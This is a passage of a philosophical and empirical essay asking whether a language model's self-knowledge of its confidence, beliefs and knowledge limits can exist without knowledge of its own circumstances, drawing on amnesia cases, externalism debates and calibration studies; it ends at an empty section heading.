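Amnesia is a real but partial comparison. *A Social–Cognitive Neuroscience Analysis of the Self* (Klein, Rozendal and Cosmides, 2002) describes D.B., a 78-year-old man whose heart had stopped while he was playing basketball. He was disoriented for time and place. When read 24 cue words and asked for a personal memory related to each, he could not recall a single event from his life. His family judged the six answers he gave to be false memories made from fragments of his distant past. He had also lost much of his factual knowledge. He thought British explorers had discovered America around 1812, and he correctly answered 42% of 36 questions about his own life, compared with 92% for two healthy people of similar age.

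Klein and colleagues then asked D.B. and his daughter each to rate how well 60 adjectives described him. Their ratings correlated at 0.64, almost the same as the 0.62 for the healthy parents and their children. A general tendency to give parents flattering traits probably doesn't explain this, because D.B.'s ratings of himself correlated at only 0.30 on average with the other children's ratings of their own parents, and he accepted 14 unflattering traits as at least somewhat true of himself. His knowledge of other people was less well preserved. His ratings of his daughter correlated at 0.23 with her ratings of herself, compared with 0.61 in the healthy families.

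D.B. therefore knew what he was like much better than he knew his past, his surroundings or his daughter. But knowledge of one's traits could be a stored summary that no longer depends on those traits, which would make it accurate but not grounded. Klein and colleagues tested D.B.'s memory about two months after his heart attack, and his daughter had known him for decades, so her agreement with him can't show whether he was sensing his present dispositions or remembering old ones.

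The case of K.C., a patient whose personality changed, is more informative. A motorcycle accident in 1981 left him with no memory of the events of his life. According to *Memory as Social Glue*, he and others described him as thrill-seeking and extroverted before the accident, and he was reserved afterwards. *Preserved Self-Evaluation in Amnesia Supports Access to the Self through Introspective Computation* (Juskenaite, Quinette and colleagues, 2016) reports that more than ten years later, his ratings of himself matched his mother's ratings of his current personality, not her ratings of his old one. Endel Tulving, the psychologist who tested K.C., concluded that he had updated his general knowledge of himself. Juskenaite and colleagues suggest that some patients might instead imagine a situation, notice how they are inclined to react and infer the trait from that. This would be much closer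 to introspection as it applies to language models. To test this, researchers would have to question patients soon after a personality change, before they could have learned about it in other ways, and Juskenaite and colleagues knew of no such study.

Other patients' views of themselves did not keep up with how they had changed. *Who Are You?* followed seven people with severe anterograde amnesia, which prevents the formation of new memories. Their ratings of themselves were stable for a year but differed from their caregivers' ratings of them. The gap shrank when the caregivers rated what the patients had been like before their injuries, so the patients seem to have been reporting old summaries of themselves. *Retrograde amnesia abolishes the self-reference effect in anterograde memory* (Stendardi, De Luca and colleagues, 2023) describes S.G., who had lost memories from before his brain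 injury and was less certain about his own traits. Together, the cases suggest that knowledge of one's dispositions can survive the loss of most other knowledge about oneself, but that it may become outdated.

The comparison with a language model is limited. All these patients still knew that they were human and what human lives are like. D.B. knew where he was born and which high school he had attended, and K.C. kept most of the facts about himself that he had learned before his accident, so neither was much like a model that has never heard of AI. The researchers also tested what patients knew about their lasting traits, whereas a model's doubt about one answer is a passing state. More importantly, the patients had all known their circumstances before they were injured or fell ill. Even K.C., whose view of himself came to fit his new personality, could draw on what he had learned before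 the accident. The patients are evidence that self-knowledge can survive the loss of much of a person's knowledge of their circumstances, but not that a mind could acquire self-knowledge without ever having known its circumstances.

### Three claims of separability

These cases matter much more for some of the three senses of separability than for others. Elwood and the revised GamerFriend support separability in concept, because their descriptions contain no obvious contradiction. Someone who rejects this kind of separability would have to find a hidden one. Content externalism, the view that what a belief is about depends partly on the believer's surroundings, might supply one if it implied that believers can't know what they believe without knowing their surroundings.

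The imagined systems give much less support to the claim that training can separate introspective self-knowledge from situational awareness. Kokotajlo's accounts of how his three systems would develop are plausible guesses, and a coherent description of GamerFriend does not guarantee that any training run would produce it. Nobody appears to have trained a language model without situational facts and then tested its introspection. One clear success would establish the claim, but a failure would be weaker evidence against it because other data or another training objective might have worked.

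Separability that lasts in use is the hardest kind to establish, because the model must stay ignorant of its situation in practically every conversation, and a single user could tell it. GamerFriend would be especially vulnerable because it has a concept of itself and, as Kokotajlo describes it, acts on facts about itself even when it learns them indirectly. OracleBot might be less vulnerable, since a user who told it "you are OracleBot" would only be giving it another sentence about OracleBot.

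Forgetting could help keep a model ignorant of its situation, as it did for D.B., who could not retain new information for more than a few moments. If developers leave a model's weights fixed after release and give it no memory between conversations, it loses whatever it works out about its situation when each conversation ends. It could then stay ignorant across thousands of short conversations but still work out its situation during a single long one.

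## Philosophical arguments that self-knowledge depends on knowing one's circumstances

Elwood, the amnesiac soldier, and the revised GamerFriend support conceptual separability only if their descriptions contain no hidden contradiction, and there are philosophical reasons to suspect that they do contain one. People may be unable to know what they believe without knowing something about their surroundings, or to report on themselves without knowing which thing they are. A report on one's beliefs may also have to draw on a picture of oneself that includes one's circumstances. If any of these claims were true, no choice of training data or objective could give a model introspective self-knowledge without some situational awareness.

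### Thoughts that depend on the surroundings

Content externalism is the view that what a thought is about depends partly on the thinker's environment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism and Self-Knowledge* (2013) sets out the best-known argument for it, a thought experiment about a planet called Twin Earth. The planet looks just like Earth, but the liquid in its rivers and taps is a different compound, XYZ, which looks and tastes like water. Oscar lives on Earth and has an exact double on Twin Earth, and neither knows any chemistry. When Oscar says "water is wet", he is talking about H2O, and when his double says it, he is talking about XYZ. Since the two are internally identical, the difference in what they are talking about must come from their environments.

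"Chicory" and "endive" are a real example, since they swap meanings between British and American English. A Briton and an American who can't tell the two plants apart could be in the same internal state and still mean different plants by "chicory".

Some philosophers apply externalism to language models. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, argue that even if a model receives only strings of text, the histories of those strings may be enough to connect its words to the world. On this view, a model's word "water" can refer to water because the model learned from text written by people who drank water and swam in it. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) also uses externalism to interpret AI systems. It stresses that what "Paris" refers to does not depend on the speaker's beliefs about its reference or on the symbol's role in a neural network's calculations.

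Externalism seems to make self-knowledge depend on knowledge of the world:

1. What a thought is about depends partly on the thinker's surroundings.
2. To know what they are thinking, a thinker must be able to tell that thought apart from the one they would have had in different surroundings.
3. Nobody can tell such thoughts apart without knowing about their surroundings.
4. So nobody can know what they are thinking without knowing about their surroundings.

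Boghossian's *Content and Self-Knowledge* (1989) supports the third premise with imaginary coins that look alike but are worth five or ten cents depending on which mint made them. Nobody could learn a coin's value just by looking at it, because they would also need to know which mint it came from. If the content of a thought also depends on its relations to things outside the thinker, introspection can't reveal it.

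For a person, the relevant surroundings are things like rivers and taps, which a model could know about without knowing anything about its developers. But a model trained only on text has no contact with water except through what people wrote. The content of its thoughts about water comes from how it was trained, so if it had to know where that content came from, it would have to know at least some facts about its own situation.

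The philosopher Tyler Burge rejects the second premise. *Burge on 'basic self-knowledge'* (2004), a set of lecture notes, quotes his main argument, which concerns judgments such as "I am thinking that water is wet". Making this judgment must include thinking that water is wet. *Deference and Self-Knowledge* explains that the outside factors that fix the content of the thought therefore also fix the content of the judgment about it. Oscar correctly judges that he is having a thought about water, his double correctly judges that he is having a thought about XYZ, and neither needs to know any chemistry. Burge compares this with perception. People can know that they are looking at a barn without first knowing all the conditions that make such knowledge possible, such as the absence of fake barns nearby.

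If Burge is right, a model needs the right kind of history to think about water, but it doesn't need to know that history to know what it is thinking.

### The traveller who doesn't notice the switch

In Boghossian's objection to Burge, a traveller unknowingly moves back and forth between Earth and a twin planet, staying long enough each time for their words to take on the local meanings. Their word "arthritis" expresses the ordinary concept on Earth, but on the twin planet it expresses a broader one, "tharthritis", which covers all rheumatoid ailments.

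Boghossian accepts that people don't normally have to rule out such alternatives. Someone can know that there is a dime in their hand without checking the neighbourhood for counterfeits. But if a lot of counterfeit money is circulating nearby, they have to rule out that the dime is counterfeit, even if they have never heard about the counterfeits. The traveller is in the same position, and could rule out the wrong concept only by finding out which planet they are on.

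Burge would answer that the traveller's judgment about their present thought is still correct, because it contains that thought. He concedes that a traveller who later learns about the switches might not be able to say whether yesterday's thought was about one thing or the other. Boghossian builds an argument on this concession:

1. If the traveller forgets nothing, they know tomorrow whatever they know today.
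2. The traveller forgets nothing.
3. Tomorrow, the traveller does not know what they are thinking today.
4. So the traveller does not know it today either.

Philosophers have disputed every premise. A person who knows there is a barn nearby can lose that knowledge without forgetting anything, for example by entering a county full of fake barns. Some hold that the contents of memory change with the surroundings, which could count as a kind of forgetting. Burge holds that memory, when it works properly, preserves the original thought, so the traveller still knows tomorrow what they thought today, even though they can't say how it differs from its twin thought.

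Even if the traveller lacks self-knowledge, it doesn't follow that everyone who is ignorant of their surroundings does. Some philosophers reply that unnoticed switches are common, since a word like "pragmatism" means slightly different things in different philosophical circles. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Warfield answers that frequent switches would show only that externalism and this kind of self-knowledge don't occur together in our world, not that they couldn't. That answer is enough to defend the claim that self-knowledge and situational awareness are separable in concept, which requires only one coherent case.

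Goldberg gives another version of the argument that doesn't rely on memory. In this version, the traveller has learned about the switches but can't tell which planet they are on. They realise that their own words could have either of two meanings, and they have no way to tell which is correct. If Goldberg is right, partial knowledge of one's circumstances can be worse for self-knowledge than no knowledge of them, because a traveller who had never heard of Twin Earth would not face this doubt.

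### How much Burge's reply covers

Boghossian also argues that Burge's reply covers very few cases. A judgment guarantees its own truth only if it contains the thought it is about. "I believe that writing requires concentration" does not guarantee its own truth, because a person can be wrong about what they believe. "I just now thought that writing requires concentration" does not either, because the earlier thought is not part of the later judgment. People also differ in how well they report their inner states, and adults mostly do it better than children. Boghossian takes this as a sign that self-knowledge is an achievement that depends on evidence, rather than an automatic result of judging.

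A model's judgment that it is unsure whether the Danube flows through ten countries isn't self-verifying either, because the model could make it while its internal state strongly favoured one answer. Burge's argument would show that the model knows what its doubt is about, but not that it knows it is in doubt.

However, externalism mainly casts doubt on knowledge of what a thought is about. Moving the traveller between planets changes the subject of their thoughts, but nothing in the story changes how sure they are. The traveller on Earth and a double on the other planet could both be 60% confident in what they express as "I have arthritis", even though the words express different thoughts. So externalism gives little reason to think that a model needs situational facts to know how confident it is. But whether its confidence matches how often it is right depends on the world as well as on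 the model.

### Knowledge of the world from an armchair

McKinsey (1991), in *Anti-Individualism and Privileged Access*, argues in the opposite direction. If externalism is true and people can know their own thoughts just by reflecting, they should also be able to learn about the outside world just by reflecting, which seems absurd. The paper sets out three claims, in which E stands for whatever fact about Oscar's surroundings makes it possible for him to think about water:

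1. Oscar knows, without investigating the world, that he is thinking that water is wet.
2. That Oscar is thinking that water is wet necessarily depends on E.
3. Nobody can know E without investigating the world.

Whether these claims conflict depends on what "necessarily depends" means. Suppose nobody could have existed without the mother they had. Then Oscar's thinking about water necessarily depends on his mother having existed, but he can't discover her existence by reflecting on the thought. If the second claim describes this kind of dependence, all three claims can be true. McKinsey thinks Burge's defence relies on this reading.

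McKinsey objects that this reading makes externalism trivial, because almost every mental state of every person depends on outside objects in this sense. To say anything interesting, externalists must mean that E can be deduced from the thought by reasoning alone. But then Oscar can deduce E without investigating his surroundings, and the third claim is false.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several replies. One is that Twin Earth shows only that contact with water is enough for thinking about it, not that it is necessary. Burge suggests that someone with no water and no community could form the concept of water by hypothesising that there is a molecule made of hydrogen and oxygen. Martin Davies and Crispin Wright reply instead that the deduction is valid but can't give anyone a new reason to believe its conclusion, because anyone who accepts the premises has already taken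 E for granted. On this view, the argument is close to begging the question.

Others give up the first claim, arguing that people need experience of the world to acquire concepts like water. Defenders of armchair self-knowledge can allow for a "training period" in which a thinker acquires concepts, after which no further investigation is needed. A language model learns about water during a literal training period, but this doesn't require it to know that it was trained.

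How much E reveals about one's surroundings matters more for separability than which reply succeeds. If the first claim is false, knowing one's thoughts may require knowing E, and if the third is false, anyone who knows their thoughts could work out E. Either way, self-knowledge would be linked to the surroundings, but only to a small extent. The most defensible candidate for E, which the encyclopedia traces to Brown and Boghossian, is that either water or a community with the concept of water exists or once existed. Any model trained on ordinary text would know this, but it could still have no idea who trained it or whether it was being tested.

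McKinsey's first claim also sets a stricter standard for self-knowledge than models need to meet, because it requires Oscar to know his thoughts without assuming anything about the physical world. A model's self-report only needs to be accurate and grounded, and it can be both no matter what else the model assumes.

### Picking out the right subject

A different argument concerns who a self-report is about:

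1. A report on oneself is self-knowledge only if it picks out the right subject.
2. To pick out the right subject, the one reporting must know which thing it is.
3. A language model can know which thing it is only if it has situational facts about itself.
4. So a language model can't have self-knowledge without situational facts.

The second premise is true of some self-reports. *Two counterexamples to IEM-FP?* analyses the case of someone who looks in a mirror and concludes that they look tired. They reason from "the person in the mirror is looking tired" and "I am the person in the mirror". If they are not the person in the mirror, they have noticed someone else's tiredness. In *Immunity to Error as an Artefact of Transition Between Representational Media*, Ismael quotes a similar case from Wittgenstein, in which a person feels a pain in their arm after an accident and mistakes a neighbour's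 broken arm beside them for their own.

Wittgenstein contrasts this with saying "I have toothache", which doesn't involve recognising somebody and then identifying that person as oneself, so there is no identification to get wrong. Philosophers call this immunity to error through misidentification. Someone who says they are hungry can still be mistaken, because they may really be anxious, but they can't be right that somebody is hungry and wrong that it is them. Elwood's "I am hungry" has this immunity, which is why he can say it without knowing his name.

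Philosophers disagree about what produces the immunity, and Zakharova's *Missing the Subject* reviews the main accounts. Sydney Shoemaker holds that being in a mental state directly produces the belief that one is in it, provided the subject has a concept of that state and of themselves. The subject doesn't first have to identify whose state it is. Gareth Evans bases the immunity on the kind of information involved. People normally get information about the position of limbs in this way only from their own bodies, so they don't have to work out whose limbs they are sensing. Evans imagines someone whose brain receives signals from another person's body and who could therefore be wrong about whose limbs are moving.

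On Evans's account, immunity depends on how information reaches the subject. People whose nerves are connected in the normal way don't have to know that they are connected that way to have immunity. The same could be true of a model whose reports of doubt came directly from its own state of doubt. If so, the second premise would be false for those reports.

### Whether a model's self-reports rest on public text

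Zakharova argues that language models' self-reports do not have this immunity, because they rest on public information that would fit another system equally well. The main example is Comșa and Shanahan's experiment in which a model guesses its sampling temperature from the style of its own output. A person could similarly judge from a muddled paragraph about elephants that its writer was anxious, whether or not they had written it themselves. A model that reasons this way can sensibly ask, "Someone has a high temperature setting, but is it me?"

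The charge holds for temperature reports, because Song and colleagues found that a different model could guess the temperature from the same text as well as the model reporting its own.

The charge is harder to extend to all self-reports. *Missing the Subject* mentions but sets aside research on models' confidence in their answers, although confidence is where a model is most likely to have information that isn't in the text. Lindsey also checked models' reports against representations placed inside the network, which someone reading the conversation could not have seen.

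A model can misidentify which messages in a conversation are its own. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026) describes the conversation so far as a buffer that the model rereads at every step. Messages from the assistant, the user and the developer all take the same form, and only a label on each shows whose it is. The paper proposes that an internal "self-index" marks some messages as the model's own. Its experiments put the same text under different labels, and one test is a game in which the right move depends on who wrote the message.

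If this mark follows the label, a model should also treat as its own any words that someone else has placed under the assistant's label. This resembles Evans's case of the brain connected to another person's body. The report "I said earlier that I was sure" could then be wrong about who said it, even if the model has extensive situational knowledge. "I am unsure now" avoids this risk if it comes from the model's present state, because it doesn't depend on identifying whose message the model is reading.

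### Whether there is anyone to introspect

Zakharova's more basic objection is that language models have no lasting subject. Introspection takes time, so the subject that has a mental state must still exist to report it. The philosopher Jonathan Birch argues that chat models create only the illusion of a persisting conversational partner. Each step of a conversation is a separate processing event, and the steps may take place in different data centres. They are connected only by a written record, which the model rereads each time.

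Even on Derek Parfit's theory of personal identity, which doesn't assume a deep self, a person persists over time only if memories, beliefs and desires connect their earlier and later stages in the right way. Zakharova doesn't think a transcript is enough to connect them. A model that speaks as an introspective character is therefore like the author of a fictional diary. The diary may be full of self-examination, but the character doesn't exist, and the author wasn't necessarily introspecting while writing it.

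One response is that a subject could last just long enough for the task. A report of present doubt covers only the time it takes to consider a question and answer it, and Zakharova acknowledges that some philosophers would accept a subject this brief. The objection is stronger against reports that cover a longer period, such as "I have always found this topic difficult".

The objection may show that no current model introspects, but it does not show that introspection requires knowing facts about one's situation. If models lack a lasting subject, learning such facts, including who trained them, would not give them one.

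### What a model's "I" refers to

The third premise of the argument from identification assumes that a model has to settle what its "I" refers to. There are many candidates, and *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025) begins with the underlying model, meaning the network's architecture and trained weights. "I" might instead refer to the running process that produced the word. That process can serve many users at once, so "I" could mean all its concurrent instances or only the one talking to this user. It might also refer to the underlying model together with the saved state of one conversation.

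*Where is the Mind?* (2026) considers similar options. David Chalmers rejects the idea that the individual is the model itself, partly because its instances change over a conversation and the model doesn't. Identifying the individual with one conversation's run of the model avoids this problem, but companies sometimes switch models partway through a conversation, which would put two minds in it. Chalmers instead identifies the individual with a "thread", a sequence of runs in which each takes over the conversation from the last. *Where is the Mind?* prefers to accept that a conversation can contain more than one mind.

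"I" could also refer to the assistant character that post-training produces. Zakharova discusses Murray Shanahan's account of role-play, on which the character can be said to have beliefs and desires that the network lacks.

Šekrst doubts that "I" refers to the model when a language model uses it, and thinks the word gets its content from whatever the context makes likely. In the OLMo 2 experiments, a formatting instruction that gave no hint about the answer reversed a third of the model's verdicts on whether it was conscious. Because an actress has a life offstage, some of her statements are her own answers and others are only lines, but Šekrst finds no such difference in a language model.

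Developers may be able to choose among these candidates. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) trains models to identify with their weights, a single instance, their whole model family, a goal or a preference. Each version has its own account of what counts as the same self and when that self ceases to exist.

Most reports of uncertainty don't require deciding which of these "I" refers to. If a network is undecided about the Danube while answering a user, "I am unsure" is true of the instance that is answering, of the conversation and, for this question, of the underlying model. But "Nobody has asked me that before" could be true of the conversation and false of the model, which may have answered the same question a thousand times that day.

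The choice between the network and the character matters more. Suppose a user asks a model to play an overconfident doctor, and the doctor says "I am certain" while the network's internal state favours no particular diagnosis. The statement is true of the doctor but false of the network. Someone deciding whether to trust the diagnosis needs a report on the network. The model can supply one only if its reports depend on the network's state even when it is playing a character, but it doesn't need a theory of what "I" means. If *Making AI Intelligible* is right that reference doesn't depend on the speaker's beliefs about it, "I" could refer to the right thing even if the model doesn't know what that thing is.

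### Answering by looking at the world

Another argument for dependence starts from where self-reports come from:

1. To report what it believes, a mind must consult a representation of itself.
2. An adequate representation of itself includes facts about its circumstances.
3. So a mind can't report what it believes without knowing facts about its circumstances.

Evans gives a reason to reject the first premise. If someone asks whether you believe that there will be a third world war, you answer by considering whether there will be one, not by searching your mind for the belief. Philosophers call this the transparency of belief, because you look through the question about your mind to a question about the world.

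Alex Byrne turned this into a rule of inference, which Borgoni (2016) examines in *Basic self-knowledge and transparency*. The rule is to reason from the premise that p to the conclusion "I believe that p". Anyone who follows it will reach a true conclusion, because to reason from a premise is to believe it, even though the inference looks bad because most facts don't depend on anyone's believing them. The rule works only in the first person, since inferring that someone else believes something because it is true would often lead to mistakes.

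A model asked whether it believes that the Danube flows through ten countries could use the same procedure. It would consider the Danube and answer accordingly, without needing a detailed picture of itself or any facts about its training. Its answer would also be grounded, because it would have answered differently if it had believed something else about the river.

Some philosophers doubt that the procedure is good reasoning. Matthew Boyle points out that the inference is neither deductively valid nor inductively strong. Valaris adds that it fails under a supposition. If I suppose for the sake of argument that war will break out, I can't conclude within that supposition that I believe it will. Borgoni objects that the procedure can't produce the judgments Burge described, because it moves from one thought to another, whereas Burge's judgments contain the thoughts they are about. These objections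 concern what kind of knowledge, if any, the procedure gives, and none of them implies that a thinker must know its circumstances to use it.

A more serious worry for language models is that the procedure may require too little. A model could learn to treat "Do you believe that p?" as another way of asking "Is it true that p?" and answer without representing itself as believing anything. Such an answer would not count as introspection under stricter definitions, which require the model to represent its own belief.

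Transparency also applies less well to confidence than to belief. A forecaster can look at the clouds, judge that there is a 70% chance of rain and conclude that she is 70% confident it will rain. But someone trying to recall how many countries the Danube flows through usually has no further evidence about the river, so they have to go by how readily the answer came to mind and how good they are at remembering such things. These are facts about themselves, so this kind of self-report requires some representation of the one making it. But the facts concern memory rather than circumstances, so Elwood could judge them from his hospital bed.

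The method is least useful for explaining why one holds a belief. Thinking about the Danube might give a model reasons for its answer, such as the names of the ten countries, but would not reveal what caused the belief. Looking inward may not reveal the cause either, and Boghossian cites Hume's observation that nobody can discover a thing's causal properties merely by inspecting it. A model might still be able to tell whether it had just guessed or calculated an answer, if traces of the process remained in its internal state. The origin of a long-held belief is harder to know. A person might say that they learned about the Danube at school, and a model's equivalent would be that the claim appeared in its training text, which is a fact about its situation. A model that knew nothing about its training could report the belief and its confidence in it, but would not know where the belief came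 from.

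## What knowing one's beliefs, uncertainty and reasoning requires

A model that knows nothing about its training could still say how sure it is about the Danube, but it couldn't say where it learned about the river. Most kinds of self-knowledge are like confidence in this respect, though some depend more on circumstances. An accurate and grounded report has to contain at least this much about the model's situation:

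| Kind of self-knowledge | Example of a report | Least knowledge of circumstances | What would require more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in an answer | "I'm about 60% sure it's ten countries" | None | Judging one's chances from how well language models usually do |
| What one believes | "I think it's ten" | None | Saying where the belief came from |
| Limits of one's knowledge | "I don't know the answer to that" | None for a single question | Stating general limits, such as the date when the training text ends |
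| Considerations behind an answer | "I chose this flat mainly because it's quiet" | None, unless a consideration is itself about the circumstances | Explaining why a consideration carries so much weight |
| Lasting dispositions | "I tend to take risks" | Little more than that there are other occasions | Comparing oneself with other models |
| Internal mechanics | "My answer formed in the middle layers" | That one is a neural network, and roughly how such networks work | Naming one's own architecture |

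### Two measures of what a model knows

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) was the first large study of this kind of self-knowledge, and later work still uses its two measures.

P(True) is the probability a model gives that a particular answer is true. The researchers asked a model a question, such as who was the third president of the United States, and took one of its answers. They then gave it the question and that answer, asked whether the answer was (A) true or (B) false, and recorded the probability it gave to (A). Without worked examples in the prompt, the models usually gave probabilities near 50%, which were of little use. With 20 examples, the probabilities were reasonably well calibrated. The models judged short answers better when the prompt also included several other answers they had given to the same question.

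Kadavath and colleagues point out that P(True), the probability a model assigns to an answer being correct, is about the world. The models also had no explicit way to tell their own answers from someone else's. P(True) shows how strongly a model believes an answer, but the model doesn't have to think of the belief as its own, let alone know anything about its situation.

P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", is the probability that a model knows the answer to a question, estimated before any answer is proposed. To train models to estimate it, the researchers took 30 of the model's answers to each of many trivia questions. If 20 of the 30 were right, the correct P(IK) for that question was two-thirds. They added a small extra output to the network and trained it to predict this fraction from the question alone.

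A model with 52 billion parameters gave an 18% probability that it knew the answer, or P(IK), for the question "What state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013?" When the researchers put a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question, P(IK) rose to 78%, although the training had used only questions without accompanying text. The estimate therefore depended on information in the prompt as well as on what the model remembered.

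This ability carried over less evenly to other subjects. One measure is the chance that a question the model can answer gets a higher P(IK) than one it can't, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. After training on trivia alone, the model scored 0.86 on new trivia and 0.93 on arithmetic, but only 0.61 on story completion. Training on trivia, arithmetic, story completion and programming together raised the story completion score to 0.85.

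Neither measure requires a model to say what it is or who made it. Kadavath and colleagues also worked mainly with pretrained models that hadn't been trained as assistants, and Šekrst found that a small model at that stage rarely speaks of itself as an AI. This suggests that a model can estimate what it knows without a developed idea of itself as an AI. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the pretraining text probably included some writing about language models.

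### Two models tested on each other's knowledge

Anthropic's comparison of two models with different pretraining data used P(IK) to test for more than general difficulty. Each model had 12 billion parameters. One had read a high-quality dataset four times, and the other had read it once, mixed with a larger amount of lower-quality web text. The useful questions were those that only one of the two, called A and B, answered correctly:

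| Trivia questions | Model A's mean estimate | Model B's mean estimate |
|---|---|---|
| The 650 that only A answered correctly | 0.463 | 0.409 |
| The 826 that only B answered correctly | 0.408 | 0.477 |

Each model gave its own questions a P(IK) about six percentage points higher than the other model's questions.

When the researchers trained both models to predict what each of them knew, both scored 0.863 on A's knowledge. On B's knowledge, B scored 0.872 and A scored 0.846. So P(IK) carried some information specific to each model, but not much.

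### Later tests of confidence

Most results from 2025 and 2026 suggest that only a small part of a model's confidence is specific to that model. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) trained a Qwen model and a Llama model, each with at least 70 billion parameters, to predict which of their own and each other's answers were correct. When the models could see the answers, Qwen predicted both models' results better than Llama did, probably because it knew more of the right answers. In another comparison, the two predicted either model's results about equally well, so neither seemed to have private knowledge of its own results.

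In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) argue that comparisons like this can hide private knowledge. Two models of similar size are either both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions, so anything that predicts one model's success will predict the other's fairly well. The researchers trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly. Each probe used the internal state of either that model or another model as it read the question.

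Across all questions, a model's own internal state usually predicted whether the model would answer correctly no better than another model's state did. On questions where one model was right and the other wrong, the model's own state had an advantage of about 5% for facts and none for mathematics. The advantage for facts was absent in the network's early layers and grew in later ones, as one would expect if it came from the model's success or failure in recalling a fact. The difficulty of a mathematics question seems to depend on the problem itself, which any model can read.

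A probe can find information that a model can't report. In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) tested models' reports by asking 20 models, including versions of Claude, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, whether they could answer questions from six benchmarks. If these judgments drew on each model's own state, a model that said yes to a question should have done better on it than one that said no. On general-knowledge questions, the relationship averaged 0.037, where 0 is no relationship and 1 is a perfect one, and it disappeared among models of similar overall ability. In six of seven comparisons, the average judgment of all the models predicted a model's success better than its own repeated judgments did.

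On one set of mathematics problems, which had looked like an exception, Moran and Whiting read the responses and found that the models trained to reason were often solving the problem before saying whether they could solve it. A model can find out whether it can solve a problem this way without introspection.

*Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2026) found more encouraging results by looking at what models do instead of what they say about themselves. Seventeen models played a game in which each could answer a question or pass it to a teammate, and the goal was to get as many right as possible between them. The prompt showed how well the teammate had done on earlier questions. A model that can detect its own uncertainty should pass the questions it would get wrong to its teammate.

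Many models did this to some extent, even after Ackerman controlled for signs of difficulty visible in the question. The correlation between a model's uncertainty and its decision to pass was at most about 0.3 to 0.5, and the models also relied heavily on surface cues. *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, an interim report on the game, found that eight of 11 models improved the team's score on multiple-choice science questions, but only two did so on short-answer factual questions. Some models failed because they passed too often or too rarely, which can lower the score even when a model has a useful sense of its own uncertainty.

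These findings are compatible if models have a weak internal signal of confidence that affects their choices more than their words. *Not One Belief* (2026) gives some support for this. In its conversations, P(True) separated right answers from wrong ones well and changed mainly when someone contradicted the model. Stated confidence changed mostly in one model, Qwen2.5-7B, and those changes depended on the length of the conversation rather than on the evidence.

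### When confidence does draw on circumstances

Moran and Whiting conclude that models know what language models in general can do, but know little about their own particular abilities. If so, some of the confidence today's models express might depend on situational awareness. A model could reason that it is a language model and language models are bad at counting letters, so it will probably get a question about letters wrong. To reason this way, the model must apply a situational fact to itself.

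A model could often reach the same judgment without knowing what it is, by noticing that a question is long or obscure. Moran and Whiting found that on questions where the models disagreed, confidence followed surface features such as length and vocabulary. This fits the simpler explanation but doesn't rule out that the models used knowledge of what they are, so a model that had never read about language models might be somewhat worse calibrated. But it would lack only general knowledge about language models, and its reports would be no less grounded in its own state.

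A model can even be perfectly calibrated using only situational facts, without any introspection. Suppose it answers 60% of questions correctly and always says it is 60% sure, a figure it could have learned from a published test result. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is the same for every answer, so readers can't use it to decide which answers to trust. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gives this as a reason to measure separately whether right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones.

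Calibration also depends on facts outside the model. *Position* (2026) points out that a model can't work out how often it is right without an outside source of correct answers. It adds that current models are often overconfident and that reinforcement learning can make this worse. A model could therefore report its internal confidence faithfully and still be badly calibrated. Improving its calibration would require feedback on its answers, but the model wouldn't need to know who was giving the feedback or why.

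### The limits of one's knowledge

A model can say "I don't know who founded that museum" without knowing any more about its circumstances than a low P(IK) requires. Stating a general limit requires more, because "I know nothing about events after 2024" describes the model's training text, and "I can't look that up" describes the tools its developer has provided.

A model could notice limits to its knowledge without knowing the reasons for them. It might find that it can recall a lot about one year and almost nothing about the next, just as people can notice that they remember nothing from before age three without knowing how memory develops. The model could then report the gap accurately, though it might also infer from the gap something about where its knowledge came from.

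### What a model believes

A model can usually say what it believes by considering the subject, as people do when asked whether there will be a third world war. It is harder to tell whether the answer matches what the rest of its behaviour depends on. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) examines knowledge of language, where researchers can check this. A language model gives every sentence a probability, so researchers can compare its probabilities for two nearly identical sentences to see which one its knowledge of language favours.

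They tested 21 open models with between 1.5 billion and 405 billion parameters, using pairs of sentences of which only one was grammatical. For sentences S₁ and S₂, the direct measure of a model's preference was

log P(S₁) − log P(S₂).

Each model was also asked directly, for instance, which of two sentences was better English. If a model could consult its own knowledge of grammar, its answers should have matched the probabilities it assigned to the sentences better than they matched the probabilities from a near-identical model, such as one trained the same way from a different random start.

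Models predicted similar models better than dissimilar ones, but they predicted themselves no better than would be expected from similarity alone. Even within one model, the correlation between the two measures never exceeded 0.25. The models did well above chance by both methods, so they had understood the question. The result was the same when the task was to choose the next word, even in nonsense sentences and random strings of words, where there was no correct answer for the models to agree on.

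Song and colleagues acknowledge that larger commercial models might do better, and they didn't train any model to introspect. Their questions were about English rather than about the model, so a model could answer them well without consulting its own probabilities. The study is therefore evidence that a model's explicit judgments differ from the knowledge it uses to produce sentences. It is weaker evidence that the model couldn't report that knowledge if asked directly.

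Nothing in the study suggests that a lack of situational facts was the obstacle. The training text for the Llama and OLMo models ran to December 2023, so it presumably included a good deal about language models, but this didn't give the models access to their own probabilities.

A second game from Ackerman tests whether a model can tell what it would say. Ackerman gave models a question they had answered in an earlier test, told them their answer was wrong, without showing it, and asked for a different one. To change its answer reliably, a model had to work out what it would have said. For comparison, Ackerman also told models that their answer had been lost and asked them to choose again. Newer and larger models tended to do better, but only GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 succeeded on both sets of questions in a way that other strategies couldn't explain.

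This game requires slightly more self-location than reporting a present belief, because the model has to treat an answer it can't see as its own. The model still doesn't need to know that it gave the earlier answer in a researcher's test.

### Considerations and the causes behind them

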